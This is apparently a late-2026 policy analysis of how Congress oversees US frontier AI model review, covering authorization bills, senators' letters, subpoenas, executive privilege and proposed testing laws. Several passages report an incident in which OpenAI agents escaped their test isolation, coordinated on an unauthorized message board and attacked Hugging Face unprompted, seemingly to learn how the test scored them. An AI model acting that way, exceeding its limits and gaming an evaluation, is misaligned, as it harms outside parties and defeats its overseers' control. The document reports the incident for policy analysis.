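The House committee approved its bill in July. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would significantly increase spending to give intelligence agencies access to frontier models for collecting intelligence and conducting cyber operations. It would also create the post of chief AI officer to coordinate AI strategy across the intelligence community. The Senate bill already assigns duties to an official with that title, so the two chambers should be able to agree on the post.

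The House bill would codify and expand the NSA's AI Security Center and strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats, safety and security across the government. Congress already wrote the center into law in 2024, so "codify" probably means making its legal status more permanent. That could matter because the 2024 law lets the NSA close the center from late December 2027 if it explains its reasons to the intelligence committees at least six months beforehand.

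The Senate bill would not change the NSA's power to close the center. Even if Congress approved the test bed this winter, the NSA could shut it down along with the rest of the center about a year later.

### Offering a test and requiring one

The test bed provision requires the NSA to make the facility available, but it does not require developers to use it. Researchers can test a company's model only with the company's consent. The NSA could therefore comply with the law by opening the test bed, even if no frontier lab submitted a model.

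In 2024, the committee hoped to attract developers partly with contracts. The 2026 bill doesn't mention contracts and offers security advice instead. Advice based on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers could be valuable to a frontier lab, but the lab would have to weigh it against the risk of leaks and of researchers publishing embarrassing results.

To make developers accept testing, Congress would have to decide which models were covered and how long before release a company had to submit them. It would also have to choose an agency to enforce the rule, set penalties, and specify what officials could do about a model that failed. The intelligence bill contains none of this for AI developers, and the committee concluded in its report that the bill would have "no substantial regulatory impact". Warner has proposed mandatory testing in a separate bill.

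The committee could in principle put a mandatory rule in the authorization bill, but the commerce committees would probably object to an intelligence committee regulating commercial products. A single objection from their leaders during the defense bill negotiations might be enough to remove the rule, since negotiators removed the much milder test bed in private talks in 2024.

The voluntary version would still require the NSA to offer the test bed for as long as the center existed, even if a president revoked the June order. Researchers could also publish many of their findings, which would give the public evidence that the government's secret review doesn't provide. The bill's instructions for building the facility still need correcting, because they direct the NSA to use computing resources from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked 16 months before the committee approved the text.

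### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

At the end of November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees were still negotiating the defense bill, according to Defense Daily. Congress will probably attach the intelligence bill to it again, so the test bed, the export assessments and the House's plans for the center depend on those private talks.

The negotiators have until 3 January, when the new Congress convenes and every unfinished bill expires. If they miss that deadline, the intelligence committees will have to start again under Democratic chairs. Warner would then control the Senate committee's draft, as he did in 2024, but the House, the armed services committees and the president would still have to accept the result.

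Funding could also delay programs that Congress has approved. The government's temporary funding expires on 11 December, and Defense Daily expects Congress to need another stopgap law. Agencies generally can't start new programs under such laws, so the NSA might have to wait for a full appropriation before opening an approved test bed.

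## Letters, hearings and subpoenas on AI policy

A provision in an authorization bill takes months to pass, and negotiators can drop it in private. Members of Congress who want answers sooner can write to officials, question them at a hearing, or subpoena their documents. In 2026 most of the public questions about frontier model review came in letters from Democrats, who needed Republican votes to take stronger action.

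| Tool | Who can use it | What the recipient must do | Results on AI policy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from an individual member | Any senator or representative | Usually nothing | Detailed questions, but no known public answers from the administration |
| Request from a committee chair | A member of the majority party | Usually nothing, but a subpoena may follow | Records of chip export licenses |
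| Hearing | The chair sets the subject and date | Attend only if the committee issues a subpoena | Little public testimony on frontier model review |
| Subpoena | A committee, or its chair if the rules allow | Comply, negotiate or raise a legal objection | None known on frontier model review |

### Letters from Democratic senators

Warner has written to companies as well as officials. One letter asked six AI companies about the Defense Department, though it is unclear what they told him. In November, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering such letters.

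#### The August letter on restricting models

The most detailed questions for the administration came from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). She and fellow Democrats Warner, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick. MeriTalk dates the letter to 3 August.

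The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, asks nine questions and gives officials 30 days to answer. The senators wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, so that officials couldn't withhold the whole answer from the public because a few details were secret.

The senators asked whether a company whose model worries the government would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a danger serious enough to justify restrictions, and how they keep records when they informally ask a company to change a model. Without such records, Congress would struggle to find out whether a request had come with a threat.

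The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. As evidence, they noted in their full letter, published by the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, that a Chinese lab's stock price roughly doubled after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June. The increase shows what investors expected, but not that any customers switched. Gillibrand also called current policy "a disaster" (Fortune, 2026).

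The letter's other example is more concrete but doesn't clearly implicate the administration. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing to help. Those refusals came from the AI labs' own safeguards. The senators suggested that labs might be overcorrecting out of fear of the government but offered no evidence that this had happened here.

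The 30-day deadline passed in early September, and neither the officials nor the senators appear to have published any reply. Officials could have answered some of the questions by publishing the framework, which AI companies were able to read the day after the senators sent their letter.

#### The October letter on industry influence

On 5 October, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Bessent, Lutnick and other officials to ask whether technology companies had persuaded the administration to weaken the review. They asked for answers by 19 October. Gold described the letter as part of a "sustained push for answers".

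*共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese-language news report by 李, gives more detail on what the senators wrote. They said that a May draft from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, would have made reviews mandatory. Under the draft, the government would have had 60 days to evaluate a model, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and could have blocked a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

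According to the letter, the administration made the review voluntary and narrowed its scope after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. It then cut the testing window from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk reportedly raised concerns with Trump.

The senators based this account on press reports, so the letter doesn't independently confirm it. The order of events fits their suspicion, but officials might have changed the draft anyway, since Sacks and others in the president's circle also disliked it. The senators requested documents that could help settle the question: the drafts, records of meetings with companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent to industry, along with the companies' responses.

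They also asked what the government tests for, which benchmarks it uses, and what happens if a model fails. The August letter had asked similar questions about standards and restrictions. Warren and Blumenthal had written earlier, on 28 September, to ask the Treasury to explain the secret testing. No public reply to either of their letters is known.

### Why agencies can ignore individual members

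The administration had a legal argument for not answering. In May 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the constitutional authority to conduct oversight belongs only to the House, the Senate, and the committees and chairs to whom they have delegated it. On this view, the executive branch has no obligation to answer individual members, even the senior minority member of a committee.

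The opinion doesn't bind Congress or the courts, or forbid agencies from replying. Charles Grassley of Iowa, then the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that individual senators need information to vote on bills and nominees. The White House told him it would still try to respond to members of both parties. In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel repeated its conclusion but encouraged agencies to give individual requests due weight.

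Grassley had the better practical argument, because senators vote on the intelligence bill whether or not a committee chair shares their questions. But the opinion describes a real difference in power, since a senator can't enforce a request without a committee's backing.

Congress has made a few exceptions. One old statute requires agencies to give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, about matters within their committee's jurisdiction. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that House members could sue under the statute, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the members dropped their case.

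The export control law has a more useful exception for AI, which gives the senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls a right to information Commerce obtains under the law. Warren holds that position on the Senate Banking Committee, so she could ask for what Anthropic sent Commerce during the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce might argue that the right doesn't cover the directive, because Commerce wrote it rather than obtained it. The committee would have to keep confidential submissions private unless it decided that secrecy was against the national interest.

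### Republican inquiries

Some Republicans also wanted the administration to do more. On 24 September, Todd Young of Indiana asked Rubio, who has also served as Trump's national security adviser, to arrange formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026). Young warned that attackers could use AI against hospitals and electric grids.

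Young sits on the Intelligence Committee, but he asked for better-informed officials, not for documents or an explanation of past decisions. The administration could agree without admitting fault. It's unclear whether the discussions took place.

Republicans haven't all pressed for the same thing. In October, Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to criticize his warnings about AI as alarmist. 李 reported that Moreno thought it contradictory for Anthropic to offer shares to the public while warning that its technology might lead to human extinction. The letter did not legally require Amodei to reply.

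No Republican signed the August or October letters, and Young wrote on his own. Officials can more easily dismiss a letter from one party, especially just before an election.

There has been more cooperation on chip exports. In November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that, by May, Commerce had cleared Chinese customers to buy almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Mast's release gave Congress and the public figures on an executive decision. The senators have not yet obtained such figures through any of their letters about frontier model review.

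### The Hugging Face breach and investigations of companies

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities, though nobody had instructed them to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test scored them.

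The breach gave members of Congress a reason to investigate companies as well as agencies. When Congress oversees an agency, it examines whether officials are using their powers and budgets properly. It can investigate a company only for a purpose related to its own work, such as deciding whether to pass a law on reporting AI incidents. Congress can embarrass the company or write new rules for it, but only prosecutors and regulators can bring a case against it.

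#### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios. As chair of a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, he has more influence than a senator in the minority. He had already used that position in 2025 to demand Meta's internal rules on how its chatbots talk to children.

Hawley's inquiry is about a company's conduct, so OpenAI couldn't answer simply by pointing to the White House. But it overlaps with the government's conduct, because Hawley could ask when OpenAI told the government about the attack and whether officials had asked it to do anything differently. It isn't clear what OpenAI has given him, or whether he will publish it before he loses the chairmanship in January.

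Hawley and the Democrats who signed the August letter cited or investigated the same breach, but they didn't run a joint inquiry, which could have compared OpenAI's account with the government's.

#### The 48-hour reporting request

House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review (2026). The request also covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

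In the Hugging Face case, the reporting deadline would have depended on the meaning of "detecting". Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. If the reporting period started then, OpenAI would have had until 22 July to report. If it started when OpenAI's systems first recorded suspicious activity, the deadline could have passed before anyone at the company understood what had happened.

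A company that agreed to the request would give Congress information that the intelligence committees have no regular way of getting. It would also have to decide which members to tell and how to protect details that other hackers could use. Companies could legally decline, and those most willing to report might look the least safe because their rivals could keep similar incidents quiet.

### Hearings

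At a hearing, members can ask follow-up questions when an official avoids a question. But the chair decides whether to hold the hearing and whom to invite. Senate rules let the minority call its own witnesses for at least one day on the subject of a hearing, which doesn't help much if the chair never schedules a hearing or the witnesses decline.

In June, after Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, arranged a hearing on AI, Warren asked him for another with Bessent and Lutnick. She said senators needed "to hear directly from Trump Administration officials" about regulating AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her letter also cites one she sent Bessent on 3 June about cybersecurity in the financial sector.

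Bessent would have been a useful witness because he could have explained the Treasury's work on the framework and the clearinghouse in public without revealing the NSA's classified tests. But Warren had to persuade Scott to call him, and Scott had little political reason to let her question his own party's Treasury secretary.

The administration has since made it harder for committees to get witnesses. On 16 November, White House Counsel Will Scharf told agencies to get approval from his office and the White House's legislative affairs office before agreeing to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Previous administrations also coordinated testimony, but central approval gives the White House an easy way to delay it. A committee can respond by issuing a subpoena.

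### Subpoenas and executive privilege

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Both chambers authorize their committees to issue subpoenas, and each committee's rules determine who can do so. Many House chairs can issue them on their own, while Senate chairs often need the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel testimony to help it legislate. A committee considering mandatory testing could therefore ask how many models the government has tested and what it found. Its legal authority would be weaker if it asked for a company's secrets merely to expose them.

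#### What privilege might cover

Officials can refuse to provide subpoenaed information if the president claims executive privilege over it. The privilege is strongest for advice to the president and his closest aides. A weaker form protects agencies' internal deliberations, but generally not the facts the agencies collected.

The distinction between facts and advice would help Congress get the test results from frontier model reviews. How often a model broke into a simulated network is a fact, while an official's advice on whether to ask the developer to delay the model's release is more likely to be privileged.

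Recent changes at CAISI might blur the distinction between findings and advice. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also found that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports. Officials could use the new arrangement to argue for withholding emails about a test report, even though sending the report to the White House doesn't turn its findings into advice.

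On 10 August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege can also cover confidential communications about official presidential decisions between the president or his direct advisers and advisers outside government. This could affect the documents that Warren and Blumenthal want. A private call in which Zuckerberg advised Trump on the June order might be covered. Privilege would be harder to claim for the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire, because a company answering an agency's survey is protecting its own interests at least as much as advising the president.

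#### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

If a witness refuses to comply, Congress has three options:

- **Inherent contempt.** The House or Senate can have its own officers arrest a witness and hold the person until they cooperate. Neither chamber has done this since the 1930s, and trying it on a Cabinet secretary could lead to a standoff with the secretary's guards.
- **Criminal contempt.** The committee and then the full chamber vote to refer the witness to federal prosecutors. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison. But the prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold information because the president claimed privilege.
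- **A civil lawsuit.** The chamber asks a judge to order the witness to comply. A witness who disobeys the judge can then be in contempt of court.

The Senate can bring civil lawsuits under Section 1365 of Title 28, which works reasonably well against private parties. In 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for documents about how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. A federal judge ordered him to comply less than five months later.

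Section 1365 exempts executive branch officials acting in their official capacity, but only when they raise a governmental privilege with the executive branch's authorization. The Senate can still use the statute against an official who raises a personal objection, such as the right against self-incrimination. If Lutnick refused to hand over drafts of the June order because Trump had claimed executive privilege, the Senate could not use Section 1365 to compel him.

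The Senate could sue under the general law that lets federal courts hear constitutional disputes. The administration would reply that Congress deliberately kept these disputes out of court when it wrote the exception in Section 1365. The House has no equivalent law, so it already relies on the general one, and its experience isn't encouraging. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He didn't testify until June 2021, more than two years later and after Trump had left office.

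An AI developer can release several models in that time. Committees therefore usually get more by negotiating, such as by accepting a private briefing instead of internal emails, or by holding up nominees and funding until officials cooperate.

### The November order on federal contractors

Committees can sometimes avoid a dispute over executive privilege by asking a company for its copies of the documents. Trump moved to restrict this practice on 20 November by signing Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). News reports from early December describe the order as directing contractors to work with the White House on congressional requests.

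President Trump has ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their "communications or work with the executive branch", and to report requests they had already received. If the White House or the agency decides that communications are privileged, contractors must follow instructions to withhold them. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a congressional request, so a staff member's informal email might count. The order also sets no limit on how long the White House can take to review documents.

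The administration argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors they can't trust to keep it confidential. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes the order's warning that this would "stymie the operation of critical Government programs". The concern is fair for frontier models, since an NSA official who described a classified test to a developer wouldn't want the company to email the details to a congressional office. But laws on classified information already prohibit that, and the order covers much more than classified material.

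#### What the order does to AI companies

Many frontier labs are federal contractors, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, which received Pentagon agreements in July 2025 like the one Anthropic later lost. A voluntary agreement to let CAISI test a model may not be a federal contract, but the order covers a contractor's communications with the whole executive branch. OpenAI would therefore probably have to notify the White House if a senator asked what officials had said about GPT-5.6.

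A question about how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment concerns the company's own work, so it might fall outside the order. OpenAI would have to separate that part of its answer from anything about its conversations with the government. The order applies to pending requests and makes no exception for Republicans, so it could also affect Hawley's investigation.

#### The order's legal force

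The order took effect immediately, but it isn't self-executing, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). Agencies have to tell contractors about their new obligations, and the White House budget office has to issue guidance, for which the order sets no deadline. The obligations are likely to reach companies through new contract clauses, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). A company whose contract has no such clause could argue that it hasn't agreed to the new obligations.

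Agencies must consider punishing contractors who disobey, and can end their contracts or bar them from new ones where other laws allow it. AI developers find the threat credible because they have watched the Pentagon cut off Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

The order doesn't make a document privileged just because a contractor has it. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* gives invoices and project schedules as examples of records that may not be privileged. A company that refuses a congressional subpoena can still face contempt charges despite the order, and obstructing an inquiry is a separate crime, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress*.

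Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop the order was "clearly unconstitutional", though courts haven't settled the question. The administration's best defense is that the government can set conditions for its contractors. That defense is stronger for a short notice requirement than for an instruction to defy a valid subpoena, because such an instruction has little to do with buying goods and services efficiently.

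If the Senate Intelligence Committee subpoenaed OpenAI's emails with the cyber director's office and the White House told OpenAI to withhold them, the Senate could sue under Section 1365. The statute's exception covers only officials, and OpenAI is a private company. The Justice Department could join the case to defend the privilege claim, but a judge would still have a clear way to rule on it. Criminal contempt would be less useful, since prosecutors would probably not charge a company for obeying the White House. If committees are willing to sue, the order may delay them more than it stops them.

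Federal law prohibits most contractors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of misconduct to Congress. This prohibition doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies, so an engineer on an NSA contract would have to rely on the narrower procedures for intelligence workers. These protections cover only employees, so a company could still lose its contract for answering a committee.

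### What changes in January 2027

Scharf has told senior House Democrats that their demands aren't committee requests because they don't yet chair the committees. That argument will no longer apply when Democrats take over the committees on 3 January. They will then control subpoenas, hearing agendas and markups (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). The new chairs can reissue the unanswered questions from August and October as formal requests, then issue subpoenas if they still get no answers.

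Several of the people who asked those questions will be able to pursue them. Warner is expected to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Blumenthal a leading Senate investigative panel. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. That position would let her ask why CAISI stopped publishing.

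Warner will have only a one-seat majority, so one Democrat could block a subpoena by voting with the Republicans. He would be in a stronger position with support from Young, whose September letter suggests he shares some of Warner's concerns. Hawley will no longer control a subcommittee's agenda, but he could still join Democrats in questioning OpenAI.

Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead the House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen members have joined. After an AI system fails or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out what happened and advise Congress.

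The caucus can do this quickly because it doesn't need a committee's approval, but it can't issue subpoenas or hold official committee hearings. An AI company could give the caucus a frank account of an incident or ignore its calls. If the company is a federal contractor, even an informal question from the caucus about its government work might require the company to notify the White House.

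## Bills that would require frontier model review

Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena records of the June 2026 review, but they can't make AI developers take part in the review without a new law. Several bills would impose binding rules on frontier models. Of the two most detailed, Warner's bill would make companies give the NSA each frontier model three weeks before release, but would not give anyone the power to stop the release. The other, a bipartisan House bill called the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to companies and private assessors but let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

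### Warner's Secure AI Development Act

Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July. In his speech that day, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he argued that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. He was running for re-election in Virginia, where data centers and jobs had made AI a major campaign issue, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*.

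Tillis co-sponsored Warner's narrower bill in 2024, but Warner's new bill had no co-sponsors in August, according to AIP's science legislation tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

#### Which models the bill covers

The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Unlike the June order, it therefore covers biological weapons as well as hacking. The phrase "could be modified" also extends the definition to models that refuse dangerous requests but could be retrained to answer them.

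A definition based on capability reflects a model's danger more closely than one based on computing power. But a company may not know what its model can do until testing, so it could discover late in development that it has to submit the model for review.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to measure these capabilities. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. They would also need top-secret clearances and would lose their seats if they couldn't get them.

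The board would set the general tests, but the bill doesn't say who decides whether a particular model passes the threshold. The board would have to hold its first meeting within 120 days, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no start date for the requirement that companies submit models. A company could therefore have to submit a model to the NSA before anyone had explained how to tell whether the model was covered.

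#### What the NSA would receive

A company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". The NSA could then run the model on its own computers and change it to see what it could do without its safeguards. Giving the NSA the weights would also make a theft from the agency more serious, because whoever had them could run the model without the company's help.

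The bill would also create the test bed that the Senate Intelligence Committee has tried to establish through its authorization bills, and would go further by letting operators of critical infrastructure use it. For example, an electric utility could test whether a model could break into its control systems and fix any weaknesses before the model's public release.

After testing, the NSA would give the company security guidance, which the company could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing system. That is more accurate than "mandatory, secure testing", the term Warner used in his speech, because the bill would require companies to provide access but wouldn't require the NSA to test every model it receives.

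NIST would also run a registry of frontier models available to the public. Companies would have to register each model before release, although they could contest the need to do so. The bill's fine applies only to companies that fail to give the NSA access, so a company that did not register a model might face no specific penalty.

#### A release under the bill

Suppose a company wants to release a frontier model to the public on 22 March.

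1. It gives the NSA access by 1 March. If it also plans an early preview for selected partners, it may need to act sooner, because the preview could count as introducing the model into commerce.
2. The NSA and outside researchers test the model, and the company adds it to NIST's registry.
3. On 22 March the company can release the model, even if the NSA hasn't finished.
4. If the NSA later finds a serious problem, it sends the company guidance. The company decides what to do.

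King & Spalding points out that the bill doesn't specify what happens if testing runs past the 21 days, or how to settle a disagreement about the results. Only a company that violates the access requirement can be fined, so a company that gave the NSA access on time should not be fined, however long the testing takes. The penalty clause is somewhat confusing on this point because it counts the days on which a model is available without the NSA's guidance.

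Warner's 21-day period is a minimum, while the 30 days in the June order are a maximum, so Warner's could give testers more time in practice.

#### What happens to a company that refuses

If a company released its model without giving the NSA access, the director of NIST would notify the attorney general. The attorney general would have to give the company seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access to it. If the company did both, it would owe nothing, even if the model had already been on sale for weeks. An open model would be harder to withdraw once people had downloaded it.

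A company that still refused would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. In August, Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

The minimum fine alone is too small to deter such a frontier lab, because delay could cost it far more. If a new model increased the company's revenue by 5 percent, waiting 21 days would cost it about $187 million in sales, compared with a minimum fine of $2.1 million for the same period. The lost profit would be smaller, and a court could impose a larger fine because the bill sets no maximum. A company might also comply to protect its reputation or its government contracts.

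#### Reporting incidents

Warner would leave incident reporting voluntary. NIST would have a year to create a way for companies, researchers and others to report AI safety and security incidents confidentially. He compares this to aviation, where people report mistakes so that others can learn from them. A voluntary system may encourage honesty, but a company that wanted to hide an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face could choose not to report it.

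### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support the bill.

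They then moved the draft's rules on catastrophic risk into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. A company can estimate that number before training, so it knows early whether the rules will apply. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

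#### Duties for developers of different sizes

The bill would require every frontier model developer to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

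Larger companies would have more duties, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- **More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending:** The company would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it followed the plan. It would also send the government regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
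- **More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending:** The company would also hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough. The assessor would report to Commerce at least every six months.

The difference between the auditor and the assessor matters because a company could follow a weak plan perfectly. The assessor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and a company could choose the one it expected to be more lenient. The bill tries to prevent this by setting conflict-of-interest rules and letting Commerce revoke an assessor's license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

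The six-month schedule would apply regardless of when a company releases its models. A company could release a model in March and wait until June for the next report on its safeguards, though Commerce could order an extra assessment. The bill would therefore put the largest labs under outside supervision without requiring the government to test each model before release.

Commerce would have 180 days to write many of the rules, and most of the larger companies' duties would begin at least a year after the bill became law. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, those companies might not have to publish their plans until 2028.

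#### Incident reports

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the attack counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July.

The report would go to a new under secretary at Commerce, and state attorneys general could request a copy. Congress would get only a yearly summary with companies' names removed, starting no later than January 2028. The intelligence committees would still have no regular way to learn about a particular incident soon after it happened.

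Failing to report could cost up to $1 million a day. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate proposal from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require certain developers to send reports to Commerce. The secretary would decide which models to cover.

#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power, in Section 8, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company was using only internally. Violating an order could bring a civil fine of up to $10 million a day, about 6 percent of Anthropic's reported daily revenue. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

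The secretary would usually have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. In an emergency the secretary could skip this and issue a temporary order. The company would have 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The temporary order would expire within 45 days of receipt unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed.

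Courts generally couldn't review the order until it became final, so a company might lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the government had the facts right. The definition of an imminent risk is also loose. It covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a risk can be present long before any harm is likely. A secretary could use that wording to act early out of caution or to target a company the president disliked.

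But Section 8 would also limit the president. Federal officials could use only Section 8 to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over restrictions imposed another way. If Section 8 had governed the June directive to Anthropic, the secretary would have had to give the company written reasons, hold a hearing if asked, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Those steps would provide much of what Warner and his colleagues requested in their August letter. Commerce could still try to avoid Section 8 by arguing that its concern was ordinary export risks.

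The notice to Congress would go to the commerce and judiciary committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee would have to ask those committees for the notice, even if the order relied on an NSA warning.

The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal regulation of the AI industry proposed so far. That description fits the bill's emergency powers and penalties. Warner's bill is stronger on early access, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't require companies to give the government a model before release.

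#### State laws and Trahan's revision

In return for these federal rules, the July bill would limit what states can require. Section 9 would prevent them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to outside audits, incident reporting and disclosing catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

The June draft's broader preemption clause would have expired after three years. The narrower clause in the July bill has no expiry date, although critics sometimes still attribute the three-year limit to it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI", a concern that applies even more strongly to a clause with no expiry date.

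The FRONTIER Act's federal duties would apply only to developers above the 10^26 threshold, but Section 9's limits on state law would protect every AI developer. If a developer below the threshold built a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a state might be unable to require a safety audit, and the Act wouldn't require one either.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill in which federal rules would be a minimum. States could keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without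 him.

It isn't always obvious whether state or federal law protects people more. A state's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents would clearly be stricter than the federal 72-hour deadline. But a Utah bill that Fiefia proposed this year would have given companies 15 days to report safety incidents. If a state paired a deadline that long with a longer list of incidents to report, a court would have to decide whether speed or coverage mattered more.

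### Other proposals

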